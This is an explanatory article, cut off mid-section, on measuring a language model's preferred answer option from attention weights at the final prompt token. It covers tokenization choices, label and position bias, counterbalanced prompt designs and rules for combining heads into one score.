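# Attention from the final prompt token to the answer options as a sign of what a language model prefers

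## What is measured and what it is meant to show

Transformers, the neural networks behind most large language models, process a text as a sequence of positions. Attention carries information from earlier positions to later ones, and its weights, which are numbers between 0 and 1, give the share of attention that each earlier position receives. When a model answers a multiple-choice question, researchers can take the weights at the last position of the prompt, combine those that fall on each option into an *option attention score*, and treat the highest score as a sign of which option the model favours.

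*Attention Speaks Volumes* (Adiga, Nushi and Chandrasekaran, 2024) uses average attention to look for stereotypes in ambiguous questions about two people. *Investigating the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Prompts* (Sun and Kok, 2024) uses it to study how a user's hint affects a model's answer. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) applies a similar average to models that judge responses, including their own.

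### One question, from text to answer

Take this prompt:

> Which of these would you rather do?
> A. Translate a poem
> B. Repair a program
> Reply with A or B only.
> Answer:

The prompt has the same form as the template in *Utility Engineering* (2025), which presents two states of the world and asks the model for the letter of the one it prefers.

A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which updates them. The last token, here the colon, is the *final prompt token*. After the top layer, the model multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix to get one raw score, a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1.

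Only the logits for "A" and "B" matter for this question. The *logit difference* is the logit for "A" minus the logit for "B". If it is positive, the model leans to "A", and if no other token scores higher, "A" is the most probable reply. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) likewise took the label token with the highest probability as the model's answer. They also point out that to reply correctly, the model has to settle on a content (the poem) and then find the label that goes with it ("A").

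### What a head reads and what it copies

Each layer reads the vector at each position and adds to it, so the vector is a running total, which researchers call the *residual stream*. Each layer has a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately, and an attention part, which moves information between positions. Information from the options can therefore reach the final prompt token only through attention, but it can pass through other tokens on the way. For example, information about the poem can move to the word "Answer" first and then to the colon.

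The attention part of a layer consists of several *heads* that run in parallel. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 in total. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) analyzes Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers of 64 heads, or 5,120 in total.

Each head computes three vectors from the residual stream at a position: a query, a key and a value. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$ as it enters the layer. The query is $q_i = x_i W_Q$, the key is $k_i = x_i W_K$ and the value is $v_i = x_i W_V$, where the $W$ matrices are fixed after training and differ from head to head. The attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$ is

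$$a_{i,j} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h}\right)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_h}\right)}, \qquad j \le i,$$

where $d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The product $q_i \cdot k_j$ measures how well the query at one position matches the key at another, and the softmax turns these matches into shares that sum to 1. Suppose a head sees only three positions and the scaled products are 2, 1 and 0. The weights come out at about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. They are relative, so an option can gain weight merely because some other part of the prompt matched the query less well.

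The condition $j \le i$, called the *causal mask*, prevents any position from drawing on a later one. In the example prompt, the vectors at "Translate a poem" hold nothing about repairing a program, because that option comes later. *GLiDE* (2026) treats this as a defect for decision tasks and removes the mask, so that the vectors at each option can draw on the other options. In an ordinary language model, any comparison between the two options has to happen at the second option or later.

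With the weights in hand, the head adds up the values and passes the sum through an output matrix $W_O$. In the form that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give, it writes

$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

into the residual stream at position $i$. Queries and keys appear only inside $a_{i,j}$, and they settle where the head reads. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ settle what it copies from there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the two operations as completely separable, and nearly every difficulty with attention scores goes back to this point.

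An attention head can attend more to one option while pushing the answer towards another. Suppose a head at the final prompt token gives a weight of 0.30 to the token "A" and 0.10 to the token "B". At full weight, what it copies from "A" would raise the logit difference ("A" minus "B") by 0.2, and what it copies from "B" would lower it by 2. The head's net effect is 0.30 × 0.2 − 0.10 × 2 = −0.14, which favours "B" even though "A" gets three times the attention. Attention weights alone cannot reveal this because they contain no information about the head's values or outputs. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) describes the attention map as the half of a head that people can plot and read directly, and what the head moves as the opaque half.

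### The score in its simplest form

For each option, take the weight that runs from the final prompt token to the option's tokens, and average it over all heads in all layers. With $n$ for the position of the final prompt token, $P_o$ for the positions of option $o$, $L$ layers and $H$ heads per layer:

$$S(o) = \frac{1}{LH} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{j \in P_o} a^{(l,h)}_{n,j}$$

*Attention-guided Self-reflection for Zero-shot Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a closely related quantity called the "token contribution score". Other versions use only one layer, one head, or the label token.

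Sun and Kok averaged the attention weights over the heads of the last layer, then summed them separately for every "A" token and every "B" token in the prompt. In one example, they asked whether a sentence about sport was plausible, once without and once with a user's remark that the answer was probably (B). On Vicuna, an open 7-billion-parameter model, the remark raised the weight on "B" from 0.0112 to 0.0202 and lowered the weight on "A" from 0.0066 to 0.0044. On Mistral, another open model of that size, it raised the weight on "B" from 0.0007 to 0.0231. Sun and Kok interpreted the shift as the model favouring the wrong answer.

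These figures need careful interpretation. The labels together take less than 3% of the attention in every case, so the score depends on small differences. The prompt with the remark also contains one more "B" than the plain prompt, and the score adds up the attention to every "B", so some of the rise may come from the extra token rather than a changed view of the option. Even on the plain prompt, where the correct answer was A, Vicuna gave "B" 1.71 times as much attention as "A".

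The score is still appealing because it takes only one forward pass, meaning one run of the model over the prompt, and no training. Adiga and colleagues note that it takes less computation than causal tracing, which finds the important parts of a model by altering its internal values and rerunning it. The final prompt token is also a natural place to measure, because the model produces its answer there and can draw on the question and every option at once. However, researchers have disputed since 2019 whether attention weights explain a model's output at all, as Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) recount in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, count plain averaging over heads among the methods that have proved unreliable.

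### Three claims

People use option attention scores to support three claims, which need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the score *predicts the answer*, meaning that the option with the higher score is the one whose label gets the higher logit. Anyone can check this by running many questions and counting the matches. But the forward pass that yields the attention weights also yields the logits, which already give the answer. The score is therefore of interest only if it provides information that the logits don't.

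One possible claim is that the layers and heads where the weights separate the options *show where in the model the final position reads off the choice*. Adiga and colleagues ranked layers by the average weight on the more probable of two candidates and found the weight concentrated around the last third of the model. Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024), in *Listening to the Wise Few*, looked for single heads that pick out the correct option and found the best ones in the middle layers. The two results need not conflict, since averaging over heads and searching for the best head are different measurements, and the models and tasks also differed. But they do mean that the location found depends on how it is measured.

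The option that scores highest at an attention head can also differ from the model's answer. Tulchinskii and colleagues scored options by the match between query and key, before the softmax and without the adjustment for position. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, picking the option with the highest score at a single head was up to 27.4 percentage points more accurate than the model's own answers. The correct option often scored highest at that head when the model answered with a different one.

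Attention from the final prompt token can show at most where the final position reads information from, and the preference may have been computed earlier. Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, showed models a series of letters, one per turn, and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. They estimated from the models' answers how much weight each letter in the series had received, and separately recorded attention from the position that produced the answer. When models replied directly, they gave far too much weight to the late letters. When models reasoned in writing first, they weighted all letters almost equally, yet attention from the answer position to the original letters was still concentrated at the two ends of the series. The models had already counted the letters in their written reasoning, and the answer position drew partly on those counts.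 Xue and colleagues conclude that attention at that position reflects only the last step of the computation. The same could happen within a single forward pass if a middle layer gathers the options at an intermediate token and the final position reads only from there.

The strongest claim is that the attention causes the choice, meaning that the answer would have been different if the attention weights had been different and everything else had stayed the same. Establishing this requires changing the weights and observing the output, as Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) did in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*. They replaced only the attention pattern of a few heads, left the values unchanged, and found that the answer changed. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) makes the same distinction in a study of moral reasoning, between activity and behaviour, which can be observed,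 and causal contribution, which requires intervention to establish. Sun and Kok changed the prompt and recorded attention but did not change the attention directly, yet they conclude that the added weight on "B" "likely contributes to the model's incorrect conclusion". This may be true, but their measurements are equally consistent with the hint changing the answer by some other route and also shifting the attention.

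### What counts as a preference

The word "favours" has carried some weight so far without a definition. A model has a *preference* between two options if its choice stays with the content when the order of the options and their labels change. A single answer does not show this. The example question has four versions, and three very different models could give the same reply to the version above:

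| Version of the prompt | Model that always replies "A" | Model that always picks the first line | Model that prefers the poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. poem, then B. program | A | A | A |
| A. program, then B. poem | A | A | B |
| B. poem, then A. program | A | B | B |
| B. program, then A. poem | A | B | A |

Only the last column describes a preference. The other two describe forms of *selection bias*, a lean towards a label or a list position regardless of the option's content. An option attention score from the first row alone cannot distinguish the three, however large the gap between "A" and "B".

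Swapping the contents while keeping the labels in place, as in the first two rows, reveals a bias but not its source, because a preference for the letter and a preference for the first line produce identical replies. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved the correct answer through all four positions and found that some models avoid option D, but could not determine whether this was due to the letter or the position. *Unveiling Selection Biases* (2024) measures sensitivity to label and position separately and together. Wiegreffe and colleagues also varied both, using four positions for the correct answer and three sets of labels (A/B/C/D, Q/Z/R/X and 1/2/3/4), which makes twelve prompts per question.

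Real models fall somewhere between the columns, so it makes sense to treat preference as a matter of degree. *Utility Engineering* does this by asking each question with the options in both orders and pooling the counts. A model that always replies "A" then scores fifty-fifty, which correctly shows no preference between the options, even though the reason it replies "A" is unknown.

Much of the evidence on attention to answer options comes from exam questions, where a score that favors the correct option may show only that the model knows the material. A model may also know more than its reply shows. Lieberum and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla on a broad four-option exam, where guessing earns 25%. It scored 26% when judged by the letter it gave and 32% when judged by the probability it assigned to the text of each option. The 70-billion-parameter version scored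 68% and 65%, respectively. A method that works on exam questions might also work on "would you rather" questions, but that needs to be tested separately. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) studies choices among numbers where every option is acceptable, so knowing the correct answer cannot explain the choice.

A model may have no preference on some questions. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reports large inconsistencies that depend on how the question is asked and which model answers it. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that a single model's repeated choices mix several rankings of the same items, which could be one reason for the inconsistencies. On such a question, an option attention score could match the model's reply on every version of the prompt without indicating a preference.

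## Choosing the prompt, the reading position and the option tokens

Before computing the option attention score, an experimenter has to choose $n$, the position from which attention is measured, and $P_o$, the tokens that represent an option. The layout of the prompt limits what information the model can have stored at these positions.

### Where the prompt ends

Many multiple-choice prompts end with "Answer:" so that the next token should be a label. If the experimenter types a space after the colon, the space usually becomes a separate token, which is then the final prompt token, and the model has to produce "A". Without the space, the model has to produce " A", a single token containing both the space and the letter. In the vocabulary of Llama 3.1, "D" is token 35 and " D" is token 423, and the model learned a separate vector for each.

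*Mind the Gap* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense, 2025) compared the two endings on 15 open models. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, every model did better when the prompt stopped at the colon. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, rose from 61.5% to 63.9%. The choice of ending also changed which model scored highest. The largest gap was on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where Qwen 2.5 72B rose from 63.3% to 75.0%. (The paper's text places this gap on HellaSwag, but its full results give 76.7% and 78.0% there.)

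The study measured accuracy and calibration, not attention, but a different final token has a different query, so every attention weight read from it can change. It seems best to end the prompt at the colon and compare the attention score with the logits of " A" and " B", since those are the candidates for the next token. Choi, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Selection Bias with Node Pruning and Auxiliary Options*, avoid choosing between "A" and " A" by adding their logits. However, adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities, so one very unlikely variant can give the letter a low score even when the other variant is likely. Adding the two probabilities would be safer.

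Numbers are tokenized differently. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' tests, the tokenizer always split " 1" into a space and a digit, so the model predicts the digit at the space token, however the prompt ends.

Chat models use a template that wraps the prompt in markers for the system's, user's and assistant's turns. If "Answer:" is in the user's message, the final prompt token is the end of the marker that opens the assistant's turn, rather than the colon, and the reply may begin with a word other than a label. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put "Answer:" after that marker, as though the model had already started its reply, so that the colon is again the final prompt token.

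### When the model reasons before answering

Reasoning models write out their reasoning, sometimes thousands of tokens long, before they answer. Attention from the final prompt token helps produce the first word of that reasoning, and the causal mask prevents anything written afterwards from affecting that attention. A score from that position might pick up an early leaning towards one option, but it cannot show how the model arrived at its answer.

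The experimenter should instead read attention from the position just before the label in the model's own reply, for example the colon of an "Answer:" that follows the reasoning. To do this, the experimenter lets the model finish, finds the label, runs all the text before it through the model again and records attention from the last position. It is easy to be off by one and read from the label itself, but the vector there predicts whatever comes after the label.

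At this position the model can attend to mentions of the options in its reasoning as well as to the options in the prompt. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) therefore splits the sequence into segments, including the question, the reasoning and the answer, and measures attention from the answer to each segment. *FROST* (2026) adds up the attention that the question and each reasoning step receive from the start of the final answer, and finds that a few steps receive much of it.

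*How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied three small reasoning models on school mathematics. In correct solutions, attention from the answer tokens moved steadily forward through the reasoning and kept returning to key steps such as plans and conclusions. Human annotators found this pattern in 48 of 50 correct solutions and 4 of 50 incorrect ones. Chen and colleagues rescaled the attention weights to sum to 1 over the reasoning, so the pattern does not show how much attention went to the original question. The models' answers also run over many tokens, while a one-letter reply has only one reading position.

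For a choice between options, it makes sense to report separately the attention weight on each option in the prompt, on each option's mentions in the reasoning, and on everything else. Xue and colleagues also mark where the reasoning first states a preference. This would be a useful second position to read from, though they caution that it hasn't been established as the point when the model decides. Switching the reasoning off restores the simple set-up, but the score then applies to an immediate answer, and the model may choose differently after reasoning.

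### Which tokens stand for an option

For the line "A. Translate a poem", one could measure attention to the label, the first word, all the words, or the line break at the end. Because of the causal mask, the vector at "A" contains nothing about the poem, and the vector at "Translate" reflects just the first of the three words. Only the last word and the tokens after it can summarise the whole option.

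Attention to the label can still matter, because a head may copy the letter from there after other parts of the model have selected an option. Measuring attention to the first word works when that word identifies the option, as it may for people's names, where Adiga and colleagues use only the first token. It fails for "Save the forest" and "Save the museum", which begin with the same word. Counting all the words avoids this problem but includes tokens such as "a", which carry little information, and makes the score depend on the option's length.

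Tulchinskii and colleagues compared these choices on Llama 3.1 8B, using the best single heads. The line break and the full stop at the end of the option worked best, and averaging over the content worked poorly. The label was almost useless without solved examples in the prompt, but with five it worked well for certain heads. The ranking comes from exam questions and selected heads, so it might not hold for an average over all heads.

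*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) reports a similar division among the heads that copy words in Llama 2 7B. Some heads copy a word token by token and attend to the next token to be copied, while others copy the word's meaning and attend to its last token. So there may be no single best option token at which to measure attention, and I expect scores from an option's last token and from its label to disagree at times.

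The prompt has to include the chosen type of token, such as a line break, for every option. Choi and colleagues separated options with spaces, so their prompt has no line breaks between options to read. In the chat prompt that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues print, options A to C end in a line break, but the marker for the assistant's turn directly follows option D. Adding a line of text after option D gives that option a line break too.

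A label in parentheses can also lack its own token, because some tokenizers split "(A)" into "(A" and ")". Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, tested seven models that answer questions about images, with 48 combinations of labels and punctuation. This splitting affected six of the models, and four of those lost accuracy, by an average of 5% for Phi-3.5 and 43.4% for LLaVA-1.5.

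The choice of labels also changed the attention. In heads that attend strongly to labels, the gap between the highest and second-highest label averaged 0.65 for lowercase letters and 0.50 for Roman numerals on the same questions. A wider gap between two options may therefore come from the label set, and scores are comparable only within one label set.

### What should come before the options

The same mask determines what the option tokens can contain about the rest of the prompt. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) tested 21 models of up to 9 billion parameters on reading-comprehension questions. Average accuracy was 69.3% when the passage came before the question and options, and 54.5% when it came after them.

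Their explanation is that options which come before the passage cannot take it into account. Write $C$ for the passage, $Q$ for the question, $O$ for the options and $h_O$ for the vectors at the option tokens. If the passage comes last, $h_O$ is a function of $Q$ and $O$ alone, so

$$I(h_O; C \mid Q, O) = 0,$$

meaning that once the question and options are known, the option vectors carry no information about the passage. The final prompt token can still attend to both, but it has to match the passage to options that the model encoded without it.

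Ok and Lee first tested two other explanations. Adding five solved examples to the prompt raised scores by only 3.1 points, which suggests that unfamiliarity with the second arrangement was not the main problem. Models could also repeat the options about equally well in both arrangements, which suggests that they had not lost the options while processing the passage.

They then tested the mask more directly:

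- Encoder-decoder models, which read the prompt without a causal mask, lost only 2.3 points.
- Stopping option tokens from attending to the passage in the better arrangement cut accuracy from 69.3% to 42.5%.
- Replacing the option vectors in the worse arrangement with those from the better one, a form of *activation patching*, raised accuracy by 6.0 points.
- Repeating the options after the passage raised it by 8.2 points.

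These results are good evidence that the mask contributes to the gap, but they don't show that it accounts for all of it, since patching and repetition each recovered only part. Blocking attention also lowered accuracy well below that of the worse arrangement, so it probably disrupted more than reordering does.

A preference prompt should therefore give the question, the scenario and any criterion for choosing before the options. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' results also support this order, since moving the options ahead of the question lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score from 63.9% to 48.0%.

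An imbalance remains between the options themselves, since only the second option's tokens can encode a comparison with the first. Swapping the order balances this across prompts, but each prompt still has the imbalance. Listing the options twice would let the second copy of each option draw on all the others, though Ok and Lee tested repetition only as a way to give options access to a passage.

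### Bias towards labels and positions

In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) named selection bias and made the first broad attempt to find its source. They moved the correct answer to the same position in every question. Llama 30B scored 53.1% on the original exam, 68.2% when the answer was always A, and 41.2% when it was always D.

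To separate a bias towards labels from a bias towards positions, they grouped the questions by the label of the correct answer and calculated the percentage that the model got right in each group. They measured bias as the standard deviation of these percentages, which is zero if the model does equally well with every label. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU it was 5.5. Shuffling the letters, so that the list might run B, D, A, C, breaks the link between letter and line, but it only reduced the figure to 5.1. Removing the letters reduced it to 1.0.

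Zheng and colleagues concluded that the bias came mainly from the labels, while position bias was irregular and depended on the model and task. The second experiment isolates the effect of the labels less well than the first, because removing the letters also changed the task by making the model write out an option in full. For Llama 2 13B and 70B, removing the letters slightly increased the bias on two of the three tests.

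Newer models still show selection bias, especially when they answer at once. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the correct answer through all four places on MMLU and recorded the gap in accuracy between the best and worst place:

| Model | Immediate answer | After "Let's think step by step" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 points | 5.1 points |
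| Qwen3 8B | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

In Li and colleagues' results, bias in immediate answers does not decline steadily with model size, although they conclude that larger models are less biased. Reasoning reduces the bias more reliably than size does, though GPT-5.2 still had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese with step-by-step prompting. Attention studies mostly use small open models that answer immediately, a setting in which this bias tends to be large.

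Li and colleagues always listed the labels in alphabetical order, so the gaps they found could come from the letter or from the line it was on. *PageRecall* (2026) describes the same difficulty in a system that chose D, the last option, for 22 of 50 questions. Each question was then asked with the option texts in three arrangements, and the majority answer was used. This can reduce a bias without showing whether it comes from the letter or the line.

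Bias towards particular option labels may affect preference questions more than exam questions. Choi and colleagues found that this bias was stronger on questions that models got wrong, and Zheng and colleagues found that correcting for it mostly changed answers in which the model had little confidence. The bias is likely to have a similar effect when a model values two options about equally.

### Every order, with labels moved separately

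A simple model shows which prompts are needed. Let $D$ be the logit for the poem's label minus the logit for the program's label. Set $\ell = 1$ if the poem has label A and $-1$ if it has label B, and set $p = 1$ if the poem comes first and $-1$ if it comes second. Then suppose that

$$D = \pi + \lambda \ell + \rho p,$$

where $\pi$ is the preference for the poem, $\lambda$ the bias towards the letter A and $\rho$ the bias towards the first line. Zheng and colleagues make a similar assumption when they treat the probability of a label as a product of a bias and a preference for the content, because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The last column of the table uses $\pi = 0.5$, $\lambda = 1$ and $\rho = 0.3$.

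| Version of the prompt | $\ell$ | $p$ | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. poem, then B. program | 1 | 1 | 1.8 |
| A. program, then B. poem | −1 | −1 | −0.8 |
| B. poem, then A. program | −1 | 1 | −0.2 |
| B. program, then A. poem | 1 | −1 | 1.2 |

The four values average to 0.5, which is the preference. Multiplying each value by $\ell$ before averaging gives the label bias, 1, and multiplying by $p$ instead gives the position bias, 0.3. The first two rows also average to 0.5, but half their difference is 1.3, the sum of the two biases. Swapping the contents is therefore enough to estimate the preference, but separating the two biases requires the other two versions.

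Comparing the average of the first two rows with that of the last two also tests the assumption. If the averages differ, the apparent preference depends on the format. One possible reason is that a list starting with B is unusual. Shuffling the letters, for example, lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 67.2% to 63.9%. Labels with no familiar order, such as Q and Z, avoid this problem.

The same calculation works for the difference between two option attention scores. If that difference changes sign when the labels are swapped but the model still chooses the poem, the score depends on the label.

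Four options can be arranged in 24 orders, and pairing every order with every assignment of labels takes 576 prompts. Rotating the contents and the labels separately takes only 16 and still puts each option in every position with every label. But with rotation, an option that is not first always follows the same option. Since an option's vectors can depend on whatever came before it, using every order is better when the budget allows.

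It is also useful to run the prompt without the question as a control. *Choices Speak Louder than Questions* (Cho, So and Lee, 2025) compared the model's two highest-scoring options with and without the question. In 20% to 40% of cases with lettered options, the options alone contributed more to the gap between the two than the question did. If the poem's lead in attention score is just as large without the question, the score is poor evidence of what the model would rather do.

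### A prompt with its positions marked

The prompt in the first section ended with "Reply with A or B only", which adds an "A" and a "B" that aren't part of either option and always puts "A" first. The version below moves the instruction to the top and leaves out the letters. It assumes a tokenizer that turns each word, punctuation mark and line break (↵) into one token, with a start marker at position 0.

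```
 0 (start)
 1 Reply   2 with   3 one   4 letter   5 .   6 ↵
 7 Which   8 of   9 these   10 would   11 you   12 rather   13 do   14 ?   15 ↵
16 A   17 .   18 Translate   19 a   20 poem   21 ↵
22 B   23 .   24 Repair   25 a   26 program   27 ↵
28 Answer   29 :
```

Attention is measured from position 29, the final prompt token. The labels are at 16 and 22, the contents are at 18–20 and 24–26, and the line breaks, where the model can store summaries of the options, are at 21 and 27. Real tokenizers may split a long word or merge a question mark with the line break after it, so the experimenter should print the tokens and check the positions for each model.

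Both options have three words, so every position stays the same across the four versions. Exchanging the tokens at positions 16 and 22 swaps the labels, exchanging those at 18–20 with those at 24–26 swaps the contents, and doing both gives the fourth version.

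## Recording the weights and combining them into one score per option

After choosing the reading position and the option tokens, an experimenter must record the attention weights and combine them into one score per option. In Llama 3.1 8B, each option token receives 1,024 weights from the final prompt token, one for each attention head. Different reasonable ways of combining these weights can give different options the highest score on the same forward pass.

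### Getting the weights out of the model

Companies that offer a model only through an online service do not usually return its attention weights. Sun and Kok, for example, measured the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but could record attention only for Vicuna and Mistral. Attention can also be unavailable for a model with public parameters if somebody else runs it. Xue and colleagues tested seven models and ran three of them through a service that returned scores for only the 20 most likely tokens. They got answers but no attention data from those three, two of which had public parameters.

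Even when the model runs locally, the weights may be unavailable, because the fast attention routines in common use process the text in blocks and never store them. A slower routine, usually labelled "eager", computes the full table of weights and can return it. When the first run returned no weights, Xue and colleagues passed the same text through the model again with eager attention.

Each full attention table has a row and a column for every position, so its size grows with the square of the prompt's length. For a 10,000-token prompt, the 1,024 tables of Llama 3.1 8B hold about 100 billion numbers, or 200 gigabytes at two bytes each. The option attention score needs only the last row of each table, about 20 megabytes in total. To get just those rows, the experimenter can run the fast routine on all but the final prompt token, keep the keys and values, and then process the final token alone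 with the eager routine.

Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025) present a method in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* that uses one row per head. It raised the peak memory of Llama 3.1 8B from 16,088 to 17,998 megabytes on a summarization task. Attention rollout, an older method that multiplies the full tables of successive layers, averaged 42,649 megabytes on the texts it finished.

Three checks catch most recording errors:

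- The weights in the row should sum to 1, apart from rounding.
- The row should belong to the final prompt token. If the software pads shorter prompts on the right to match longer ones, the last row belongs to padding.
- The logits should come from the same pass as the weights. The fast and eager routines round differently, which can change the answer when two options are nearly tied.

Some recent models also have layers that don't produce a full row of weights, either because each position can see only the most recent tokens or because the layer uses a form of attention without softmax. Xue and colleagues recorded the weights from five full-attention layers in each of their four local models. An average over "all layers" of such a model covers only the layers that produce comparable weights, so the experimenter should list those layers.

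### From tokens to an option

Each head now supplies a weight for every token of every option. Adding them up gives the head's *attention mass* on option $o$:

$$m^{(l,h)}(o) = \sum_{j \in P_o} a^{(l,h)}_{n,j}$$

Dividing by the number of tokens, $|P_o|$, gives the mean weight per token instead:

$$\bar m^{(l,h)}(o) = \frac{m^{(l,h)}(o)}{|P_o|}$$

Summing the attention weights over an option's tokens favours long options. A head that spreads its attention evenly over the prompt gives a six-token option three times the total weight of a two-token option, whatever the options contain. Taking the mean removes this advantage but can penalise long options. If a head attends almost only to the line break at the end of an option, the other tokens add almost nothing to the sum but still increase the denominator.

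Using options of equal length, as in the example prompt, avoids the problem because the sum and the mean then rank them in the same order. When the lengths have to differ, it helps to report both the sum and the mean, or to use the attention weight on a single token of the same kind in each option.

### Combining heads and layers

Let $G$ be the set of heads that count, each identified by its layer and its number within the layer. The mean over those heads is

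$$S_G(o) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{(l,h) \in G} m^{(l,h)}(o).$$

If $G$ contains every head, this is the simple score from the first section. It can also contain the heads of one layer, of a band of neighbouring layers such as the last third, or a short list of selected heads. The main alternative to the mean is the maximum:

$$S_{\max}(o) = \max_{(l,h) \in G} m^{(l,h)}(o)$$

The following invented example has two layers of two heads. Option A has two tokens and option B has six.

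| Head | Mass on A | Mass on B | Per token, A | Per token, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, head 1 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Layer 1, head 2 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Layer 2, head 1 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.020 | 0.047 |
| Layer 2, head 2 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.150 | 0.020 |

Different rules give different winners:

| Rule | A | B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass, mean of all heads | 0.10 | 0.145 | B |
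| Weight per token, mean of all heads | 0.05 | 0.024 | A |
| Mass, mean of layer 2 | 0.17 | 0.20 | B |
| Mass, largest single head | 0.30 | 0.28 | A |
| Mass, largest head in each layer, then the mean of the layers | 0.17 | 0.20 | B |

Both heads in layer 1 give every option token the same weight, so B has three times the mass of A because it has three times as many tokens. These weights contain no information about the choice, yet they account for most of B's lead in the first row of results. Restricting the score to layer 2 shrinks the lead from 0.045 to 0.03.

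The two heads of layer 2 give more weight to different options. The mean averages each option's weights across both heads. The maximum takes A's score from head 2 and B's from head 1, so it compares weights from different heads and leaves out the weight of only 0.04 that head 1 gave A.

The mean has the opposite weakness. In head 2 of layer 2, A leads by 0.18, but in a model with 1,024 heads, a lead of that size in a single head would move the mean by less than 0.0002. Xue and colleagues chose a small set of heads for most of their measurements, because averaging over all heads would have mixed attention to the letters with attention that served other purposes. They used all heads of the recorded layers for one comparison, in which models played ten counting games in a row. The letters of the current game together received 4.5% of the attention in the first three games and 3.8% in the last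 three.

Agreement between rules is also weaker support than it appears, because rules that start from the same attention weights can easily share an error. Lopardo and colleagues show seven explanations of one model's judgment of a text's sentiment, two of them based on attention. Those two, the mean and the maximum over heads, both ranked "popular" as the most important word, and none of the other five methods did. Neither attention rule can show that a word counted against the model's judgment, since attention weights are never negative.

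An experimenter who tries enough rules will probably find one that matches the model's answers on a small set of questions. It is safer to fix the rule in advance, or to choose it on one set of questions and test it on another.

### Difference, ratio or share

The simplest comparison between two scores is the difference, $S(A) - S(B)$. With the averaged masses from the example it is −0.045. The ratio is 0.69, its logarithm is −0.37, and A's share of the attention on the two options is

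$$\frac{S(A)}{S(A)+S(B)} = \frac{0.10}{0.245} \approx 0.41.$$

On a single prompt, the difference, ratio and share always favour the same option, but they can differ on which of two prompts favours it more. If $S(A)$ and $S(B)$ are 0.002 and 0.001 on one prompt and 0.20 and 0.10 on another, the difference is 100 times larger on the second, but the ratio and share are the same. Ratios and shares are therefore easier to compare between prompts in which the options receive different amounts of attention overall. They don't show how much attention the options received in total, so $S(A)+S(B)$ should be reported with them. Xue and colleagues report the letters' shares relative to one another and, for some analyses, the fraction of all attention that reached the letters.

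The order of averaging across heads and converting to shares can also change which option scores higher. Suppose one head has attention masses of 0.01 on A and 0.03 on B, and another has 0.30 on A and 0.20 on B. Averaging first gives 0.155 for A and 0.115 for B, which favours A. Converting each head's masses to shares first gives A 25% and 60%, an average of 42.5%, which favours B. The second calculation weights the two heads equally, although one puts only 4% of its attention on the options and the other puts 50%.

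Researchers face a similar problem with yes/no questions. Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, recount that earlier work on the tendency to answer "No" looked for "negative attention heads" that produce it. A negative attention score for such a head should be high only if the head attends strongly to the two answer words and favours "No" between them. One formula with this property multiplies the total by the log ratio:

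$$\left(m_{\text{No}} + m_{\text{Yes}}\right) \log \frac{m_{\text{No}}}{m_{\text{Yes}}}$$

An attention head that puts 0.4 of its attention on "No" and 0.2 on "Yes" scores 0.42, while one that puts 0.002 and 0.001 on them scores 0.002, although the ratio is 2 in both cases.

Logarithms are also useful for combining the two orders of the options. Suppose a model has no preference, but its heads give whichever option comes first twice the attention of the other. The poem-to-program ratio is 2 when the poem comes first and 0.5 when the program does. The average of the two ratios is 1.25, which looks like a mild preference for the poem. The average of their logarithms is 0, which correctly indicates no preference.

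### Subtracting a baseline

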